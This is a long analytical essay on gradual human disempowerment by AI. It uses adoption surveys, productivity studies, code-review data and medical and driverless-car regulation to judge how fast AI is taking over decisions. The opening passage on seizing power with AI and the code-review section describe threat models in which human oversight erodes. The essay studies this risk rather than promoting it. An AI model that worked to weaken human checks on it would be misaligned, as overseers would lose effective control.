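Controlling one institution falls far short of controlling everything. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, and that people who have power now would fight hard to keep it. People might also hesitate to use AI systems to seize power if they feared the systems would turn on them. A parliament can cut an army's budget, a court can strike down a regulation, and customers can leave a developer whose advice turns out to be biased. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power should explain why such corrections would fail.

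Checks between institutions could fail if the institutions have all adopted AI. If a ministry drafts its rules with one company's model and the court reviews them with the same model, the court may miss whatever the ministry missed. The formula leaves this out because it adds institutions up as if they were independent. It can therefore understate the damage when two institutions lose control together, and may overstate it when one loses control among healthy ones.

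The case that narrow adoption would be enough is therefore much stronger in some countries than in others. A large industrial democracy depends on its people's work, so its government would still need most of its citizens even if it automated its army. An oil-rich autocracy can fund itself without taxing its people, so it mainly needs its soldiers, police and officials. If AI replaced them, the government could lose its last strong reason to care what the population wanted, even if hardly any private firms in the country had adopted AI.

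## How fast AI use is spreading

In late 2025, estimates of AI adoption from American surveys ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, explains how these estimates could all be right. The Census Bureau asks firms, and 18% of them had used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers, and 41% used generative AI, which produces text, code or images, in their jobs. The Atlanta Fed asks executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. On that measure, 78% of the workforce had an employer that used some kind of AI, and 54% had one that used large language models.

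The Atlanta Fed's figures come closest to measuring access. A cashier whose bank uses an AI model to detect fraud counts towards the 78%, even if she has never used a chatbot.

Allen attributes most of the disagreement to some surveys counting firms and others counting people. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers and use AI the most. But this can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's survey by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, while executives may feel pressure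 to report that theirs does.

Survey questions that list examples may also raise the figures, because they remind people of minor uses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in March 2026 said they had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks. In the bureau's survey of firms that month, 19% reported using AI.

### The apparent stall of 2025

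Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. But use at the largest firms seemed to be slipping. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely seen chart from the investment firm Apollo that showed their rate of use falling from about 14% to 12% that summer. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that use weighted by employment had fallen one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

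Surveys of workers showed AI use at work rising in 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey recorded its fastest growth in AI use at work in the quarter to November. beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports Gallup's finding that daily use rose from 8% to 10% of employees between the second and third quarters.

The Census Bureau then changed its question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements now counted. Reported use in manufacturing more than doubled when the question changed. The old and new figures therefore aren't comparable, and nobody can tell whether the old measure would have kept falling. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census data, shows that the new measure has risen.

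| Two weeks ending | US firms using AI in any function |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 March 2026 | 18.9% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026, after another change of wording | 25.0% |

Growth was slow at first. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* that in March Goldman Sachs still described adoption as essentially flat. Adoption sped up in the spring, and large firms led. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rise from around 30% in February to 41% in October. The survey's wording changed again after an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first result under the new name was 24.2%, slightly below the previous one, but the series had moved by that much before.

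Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. This suggests that by then firms were not badly underestimating the obstacles to adoption.

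### How much workers use it

Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked about AI in the Real-Time Population Survey every quarter since August 2024 (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% by May 2026, according to their Equitable Growth column, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

Someone who asked a chatbot one question in the spring counts as a user in that figure. Stricter measures give much lower numbers. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. If these users work about as many hours as everyone else, they had AI's help for an average of 16% of their work hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

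In 2024, 28.2% of workers were weekly users and AI assisted 4.1% of hours, so the same calculation gives about 14.5%. The number of users grew by nearly 40%, while the time each spent with AI grew by about 10%. Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, although the blog is right that existing users were also using AI more.

In the third quarter, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI fell to 5.3%, according to *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. This may not be a real decline. People report their daily use in broad bands such as one to four hours, and the researchers take the midpoint of the range that the answers allow, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains, so a modest change in habits can move someone into another band. Gallup's figures rose that August, when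 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily, double the daily share little more than a year earlier.

Many workers who use AI seem to spend very little time in AI tools. ActivTrak, which sells software that records what people do on their computers, analysed 443 million work hours at 1,111 organisations. Exame reports that 57% of the AI users there spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools, or under 25 minutes in a 40-hour week. The organisations are ActivTrak's customers, so they may not be typical. The software may also miss some of AI's influence. If a lawyer spends an hour correcting a letter that a chatbot wrote in ten seconds, she might report an hour of assisted work, but the software would record only a moment in the chatbot.

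| What the figure measures | Share | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI every day | 16% | August 2026 | Exame |
| Work hours with AI's help | 5.3% | Third quarter of 2026 | Exame |

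The pattern is similar elsewhere. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. By October, a revised version covered seven countries and put the share of firms at 78%, according to the Bulgarian newspaper article *Парадоксът на 2026* (24 Chasa, 2026), though adding countries may account for some of the increase. *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two thirds of South Korean workers used generative AI for work in 2026, up from about half the year before, and that the time they said it saved them rose from 1.5 to 3.7 hours a week. Korean users seem to have deepened their use much faster than American ones, if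 their own estimates of time saved are reliable.

### Different habits with the same models

Equitable Growth's column calls adoption in the United States "widespread but shallow". Nearly 14,000 workers reported which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those AI regularly helped them with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the workers who did them.

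Use was highest among computer researchers, at 87%, and lowest among animal caretakers, at 5%. About 80% of chief executives used AI. Many of the people whose decisions affect large numbers of others therefore already use it. But the hour and a half a week reported in Yotzov and colleagues' survey suggests that few of them are handing it much of their work.

The column also compares actual use with "exposure" scores, which predict how much AI could help with a job based on what the job involves. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% did. To explain the gap, the column cites privacy rules and the consequences of errors in tasks that involve sensitive records. By contrast, 71% of special education teachers used AI, about twice the predicted rate. This suggests that what people use AI for differs considerably from what it can do, though exposure scores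 only estimate the latter.

Differences between people in the same occupation are harder to explain by what the models can't do, because two accountants with the same duties can usually open the same chatbot, yet one may use it for five tasks and the other for none. Age, education and sex also explain little of this variation. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning how to use it takes time. Patel could reply that people differ because the benefit is still small, and that nearly everyone would use a system that could do the whole job. The data can't rule this out, but they show that use could grow a good deal without better models.

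### Agents, spending and dependence

An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of work by itself, so the spread of agents is better evidence of people handing over work than the spread of chatbots. In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025.

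A company can count towards the 40% even if it uses agents widely only in its IT department. When McKinsey's 2025 survey came out, one of its authors said organisations using agents at scale usually did so in only one or two functions, IT Brief Australia reported. The increase shows that more large companies have moved beyond trials, but it doesn't measure how much of their work agents do.

Small firms can start using AI for almost nothing. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. Among those who used AI, 63% used it daily, and 73% paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Only 18% used agents. Low prices help AI spread quickly, but they also let firms sign up without committing to much.

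The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of businesses in the same survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners surveyed had enrolled in a business course and were probably keener on new tools than most, since the Census Bureau finds that fewer than a quarter of firms with under 50 employees use AI. The gap between using AI and fully integrating it is therefore more informative than either figure.

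Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 78% of small firms using AI said that limits on it would slow their growth and 75% said that limits would hurt their profits. Most firms would say much the same about losing other useful equipment, such as a delivery van, so these answers don't show how much they depend on AI. To measure dependence, a researcher would need to know what stopped working when the AI was switched off, and for how long.

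AI developers' revenue has grown far faster than their number of users. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue rose about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, whereas the share of American workers using generative AI rose by less than a third in the year to November 2025. Some of Anthropic's growth could have come from other countries or from rivals' customers, but much of it probably came from existing customers buying more. Revenue mostly reflects the heaviest users, and Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. Counts of ChatGPT's weekly users give too much weight to light users, because a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with the model all day.

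Cost has started to matter to heavy users. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including charges for the amount of text a model processes, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Cheaper models could increase use in these organisations even if the models were no more capable.

### Compared with electricity and computers

By May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Electric light, by comparison, had reached only 3% of American homes by 1900. Much of the difference is because people already owned phones and computers.

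A fairer comparison is how intensively each technology is used. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours it assists, which was about 5–6% in mid-2026. AI reached that level much sooner after its launch. Even this comparison overstates AI's spread, because a motor did all the work of driving a machine, while a person still does much of the work in an AI-assisted hour.

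The starting date changes the result too. Today's language models could date from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the transformer design in 2017, and personal computers from the hobby kits of 1975 or IBM's machine of 1981. The later dates are better for measuring an adoption lag, because they mark roughly when an ordinary firm could buy something useful, while the earlier ones are better for measuring the whole path from invention to widespread use. Starting AI in 2022 but computers in 1975 unfairly makes AI's spread look faster by comparison. The St. Louis Fed now publishes usage rates for generative AI, computers and the internet together (*FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*), but a common measure doesn't settle which starting dates to use. It also doesn't distinguish heavy from light use. A typist who spent all day at a word processor in 1985 and a manager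 who asks a chatbot for one summary a week both count as users.

Gradual disempowerment depends less on how fast AI use has spread so far than on how long it will take to grow from about 5% of work hours to half. The table projects the American figures since 2024 forward in two simple ways, with and without the drop in the third quarter of 2026.

| If growth continues at | Years to reach half of work hours, using data to the second quarter | Using data to the third quarter |
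|---|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points a year | About 35 | About 75 |
| The same percentage rate a year | About 8 | About 17 |

These estimates are not forecasts, and AI may never assist half of all work hours while so much work is manual. Their range includes both the two decades that electrification took and less than half that time. We can't tell which to expect from two years of data, and a single weak quarter doubles every estimate.

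### What people hand over

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has come closest to measuring delegation. Its report *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans about ten common office tasks. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7% of all respondents. Usually AI did only part of a task. Even for software design, which had the highest rate of full or nearly full handover among workers who did the task, the rate was only 10%.

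Survey respondents also reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and substantially reworking or redoing 5%. Epoch AI warns that light editing doesn't prove the work was good. It also doesn't prove that anyone checked the work carefully. A worker who reads a report closely and finds nothing to change gives the same answer as one who forwards it unread, but only the first has effective control over what it says.

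These figures also don't show who makes the decision. An analyst may have AI prepare a whole spreadsheet and then ignore it, while a manager who asks a chatbot one question a month may do whatever it recommends. The manager's case matters more for disempowerment, but almost every measure of use would rank it lower. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking major corporate decisions, but none of the surveys described here does so. The surveys can show that AI reached workers quickly and that most still use it lightly, but not how much authority it has gained.

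## What holds back results inside firms

Surveys show that most workers use AI lightly, but they don't show what would help those workers get more out of it. Studies that follow firms and workers from before they adopted AI can sometimes separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice or reorganisation. Economists have two main explanations for why a useful technology can disappoint the firms that buy it: the productivity J-curve and bottlenecks.

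### The productivity J-curve

A firm often has to pay for training, new procedures and failed experiments before a new technology earns it anything. In an invented example, a law firm starts drafting contracts with AI. In the first year the software saves 3% of staff time, but learning to use it and rewriting procedures take up 8%, so the firm gets less done than before. By the third year the software saves 12% and the adjustment takes only 1%. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern in 2021. Ordinary statistics can exaggerate the dip because they count the hours a firm spends reorganising but not the value of the skills and procedures it gains.

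A firm at the bottom of the J-curve looks just like one that has wasted its money. If the need to reorganise was holding the firm back, its results should improve later, even if it keeps using the same model.

### Bottlenecks

Most work passes through several steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. If it makes half of a process ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the fast half takes 5% of the original time and the slow half still takes 50%. The whole process takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the process *s* times faster:

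new time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | How much faster that share becomes | New total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 55% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 100 times | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 10 times | 28% | 3.6 |

A model that is far better at the same steps therefore adds very little, while one that can do more of the steps adds a lot. Gains are even more limited when work queues up. If ten lawyers draft contracts and one partner checks them all, faster drafting produces no extra finished contracts once the partner is fully occupied.

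The partner's checks, like the hospital's limit on scan readings, may exist because the model makes mistakes, so finding a bottleneck isn't enough to tell what causes it.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

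The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may have caused only part of this increase. To estimate how much, He et al. compared each developer's output with their own output before using AI, and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods tend to understate effects that grow over time.

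The developers do not seem to have simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did.

Reviewing all this code was harder. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

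| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company did not reverse merged changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate would not show slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

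Human review was an organisational limit in the sense that the company could relax it without waiting for a better model. Late in the period, the company let software approve some changes automatically. But firms have people check code because it may be wrong, so automatic approval would have been much riskier with a less reliable model.

For gradual disempowerment, how the company removed the limit matters more than how much it produced. Some of the delay in adopting AI is the time people need to check its work. A firm that saves this time by checking less adopts AI faster but also weakens effective human control.

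Other software organisations show signs of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request, which suggests they were paying less attention. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest why: a growing backlog of pull requests may push teams to adopt AI reviewers. If so, adopting AI at one step creates pressure to adopt it at the next, even if nobody planned to automate both.

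### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect on writing code carries through to published programs. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately.

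The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using two kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the person. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| What developers produced | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
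| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects they worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Published releases | 10% | 20% |

With autonomous agents included, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate whether the agents helped people publish more. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

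They attribute the shrinking effect to the human work at each later stage. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily more of one input can replace another, and they estimate it at 0.25 between the material from the previous stage and human effort. At zero, producers would need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so 0.25 implies that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who test it and prepare it for release. The exact value means little because it comes from a simplified model fitted to the autocomplete results.

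Organisations may explain some of this pattern, but part of the bottleneck was that less capable tools could not do some of the later work. Interactive agents added about twice as much to releases as autocomplete did, and autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% and commits by 34%, so more capable tools took over some of that work.

Some of the limits on results may lie outside firms. Developers launched 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find and try them. A firm that had an excellent model and had solved its organisational problems could still fail to find enough customers.

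### Practice or better models?

The two studies differ on why gains grow over time. He et al. found that developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, which fits the J-curve. But three new models came out during the same months, and the researchers could not separate their effects from those of practice. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

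To get closer to an answer, Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and so had roughly the same amount of experience with it at any given date. Their gains fell after an initial burst of activity, levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. Gains did not grow for developers who took up autocomplete in mid-2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months.

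This is the best evidence here that the model's limited ability was holding results back. If practice were the main cause, gains should have grown during the months when the model hardly changed. But the results for Claude Code end soon after Opus 4.5 appeared, and they mostly describe individuals. A developer working on her own project can use a better model the day it is released, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied also had to change how it reviewed code. Practice and reorganisation could therefore matter a good deal in a company, even if they matter little to a developer working alone.

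At the company, using AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Models may handle old, tangled code badly, or changing it may require more people's consent. The newer code also used more modern technology, so the comparison can't establish that age caused the difference.

### A year's work in eleven days

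A capable model can have a much larger effect when the organisation puts few obstacles in its way. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, July 2026). With Claude the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

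The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how Sumner did the rewrite. He ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each set of changes went through two AI reviews to find faults. The translated code did not yet run, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. In a passage Willison quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and adjusting their instructions.

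If a year's work really took 11 days, it went about 33 times faster. By the bottleneck formula, the steps that AI did not speed up then made up at most 3% of the original job. This was possible partly because the old version already defined what the new one should do. A test suite with a million checks also did most of the error-checking that would otherwise have required a person to read more than a million new lines of code.

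Few people had to agree to the rewrite either, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and so was the customer, the supplier of the model and the owner of the code. Versions of Claude Code released from 17 June onwards used the new Bun, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy. Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". A bank that wanted to rewrite its payments system would first have to satisfy its security staff and regulators, and might also have to write the tests.

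The case suggests that organisational limits can leave a large amount of models' existing ability unused, at least for work with a clear specification and thorough tests. It doesn't show that ability no longer matters, because Sumner used a model that Anthropic had not yet released and did not expect the attempt to succeed. Anthropic also profits from favourable accounts of its product, and the estimate that the model saved a year of work is Sumner's own.

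### The same chatbots under different employers

Most office work has no equivalent of a million automated checks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 Danish occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs.

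Employers strongly affected how much workers used chatbots. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Workers everywhere had access to much the same chatbots, which suggests that the gap came from how firms were organised. The comparison may exaggerate employers' effect, because they are more likely to promote chatbots where chatbots are useful.

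Even so, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This held for daily users and for workplaces that combined encouragement with their own chatbots and training. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere.

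Humlum and Vestergaard interpret these results as the bottom of a J-curve, with firms still paying for reorganisation. The absence of higher pay can't confirm this, because firms may be keeping the benefits themselves, and the researchers had no company accounts after 2022 to check. The chatbots of 2024 may also have saved too little time to raise pay noticeably. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that reorganised early should outperform their rivals in later records, even without using a better model.

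### Tasks AI could do and tasks it does

Anthropic tried to measure unused ability directly by comparing the tasks that language models could speed up with the tasks people use Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude "covered" only 33%. Employers appear to be leaving much of the models' ability unused.

The gap is hard to interpret. "Could speed up" means that researchers judged in 2023 that a language model, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. They did not test whether firms could rely on the results. The ratings reflect models from early that year, so newer ones may be able to do more. Coverage leaves out work that people do with rival products, and it counts a task at half weight when a person works on it with Claude instead of handing it over entirely. If programmers used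 Claude as an assistant for every task, their coverage would be 50%.

Anthropic says the gap may exist partly because models do some tasks badly, and partly because of laws, special software or a requirement that a person check the result. For example, a model could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this. Medical rules may well be the obstacle there, but the gap of 61 percentage points doesn't show how many tasks are held back in the same way.

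### Young workers' jobs

If firms were handing whole jobs to AI, employment should eventually fall in the occupations where AI is most useful. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

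The 19% is a relative gap, so it does not necessarily mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. If employment of young people had started at 100 in both groups and grown to 105 in less exposed jobs, a 19% gap would put employment in exposed jobs at about 85. Anthropic's report offers weaker support from a different survey. It found that young people's rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, which was barely statistically significant. Unemployment in those occupations had not clearly risen.

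Fortune (2026) reports that critics attacked the Canaries findings as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Timing is one reason to doubt them. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only that November, and few firms could have reorganised around it within weeks.

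Danish records provide more direct evidence against the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If AI were the cause, firms that used it should have hired fewer beginners than firms that didn't. However, the Danish figures end in December 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the American gap has widened steadily since August 2025, so AI could have started replacing beginners later.

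Employers could also cut back on trainees before adopting AI themselves, an example of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This would fit the Danish result.

Remote work could also explain why young workers have fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. People do most of these jobs on a computer, and many can be done from home. If beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, employers have a reason to hire experienced people instead, which would look much like an effect of AI. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work people do from home. If young workers had fallen behind just as far in the jobs done on site, remote work could not be the main cause.

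## Whether laws, liability and professional rules slow adoption

A company can reorganise its own work, but it can't change the laws that apply to it. Those laws slow AI adoption in four main ways. A regulator may have to approve a product before anyone sells it, and courts may make a company pay for the harm it causes. Only licensed people may do some kinds of work, such as prescribing drugs. The law also requires a human to make some decisions, even if software could make them.

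Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, liability and professional rules to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt. Since 2025, some of these rules have been relaxed while others have stayed in place, and European legislators postponed one of the most ambitious sets of rules before it took effect.

### Medical devices and the FDA

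American law treats most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. This has not kept AI out of medicine. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. According to a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, about 96% of the AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 came through 510(k), a streamlined process in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is much easier for another program that looks for lung nodules than for a new kind of product.

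As of September 2026, none of the devices on the list used generative AI. The need for prior approval seems to have held such devices back, although a list of successful products doesn't show how many companies applied or whether their products were good enough. Some companies are trying to bring them to market. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that two generative systems, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received the FDA's "breakthrough" status in 2026. Both draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The status helps a company develop its product and get it reviewed, but doesn't allow the company to sell it.

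A lot of medical software needs no approval. In 2016 Congress exempted software that makes recommendations to a health professional, if the professional can review the reasons independently and doesn't rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses scans. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor would have too little time to check the advice.

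In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption. Its 2022 guidance had exempted software only if it offered more than one option. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The law firm Cooley calls this a significant departure in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), but doesn't think the guidance as a whole changes very much. Another law firm, Covington, also says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

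The exemption gives companies a reason to keep a doctor involved, at least on paper. They can more easily release software that recommends an antibiotic to a doctor than software that prescribes it, even if the patient would get the same drug either way. Requiring prior approval therefore slows the replacement of doctors more than it slows their reliance on software. The requirement also depends on a product's intended use, so a doctor can ask a general-purpose chatbot for a second opinion without waiting for the FDA.

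The FDA may also loosen its rules for medical devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper issued in August 2026, it considers testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals train and evaluate physicians (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency might rank devices by how much they do on their own and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. It might also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no new requirements. If the FDA made this trade, and generative devices it would previously have refused then reached hospitals, that would mean approval had been what kept them out.

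### Cruise and Waymo

Liability can slow adoption without forbidding it, because it makes mistakes expensive. Nagar and Eaves cite a European Commission survey in which firms named legal barriers such as liability among the main obstacles to adopting AI. A company has a reason to test its self-driving cars for longer if it expects to pay for every crash or if a regulator can take away its licence.

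In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Waymo, a rival with a more cautious reputation, was carrying paying passengers in five American metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and opened in Miami in January 2026.

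Cruise lost its licence, but that didn't stop driverless taxis. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that losing the licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. They also point to Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit partly because of its poor safety record. They give regulation only a "small but helpful role", mainly through the threat of losing a licence, which every company faced. Such rules may even help a technology spread in the long run by preventing a backlash. A backlash against nuclear power severely limited its use in many countries, and a few more accidents like the one in San Francisco might have led to the same outcome for driverless cars.

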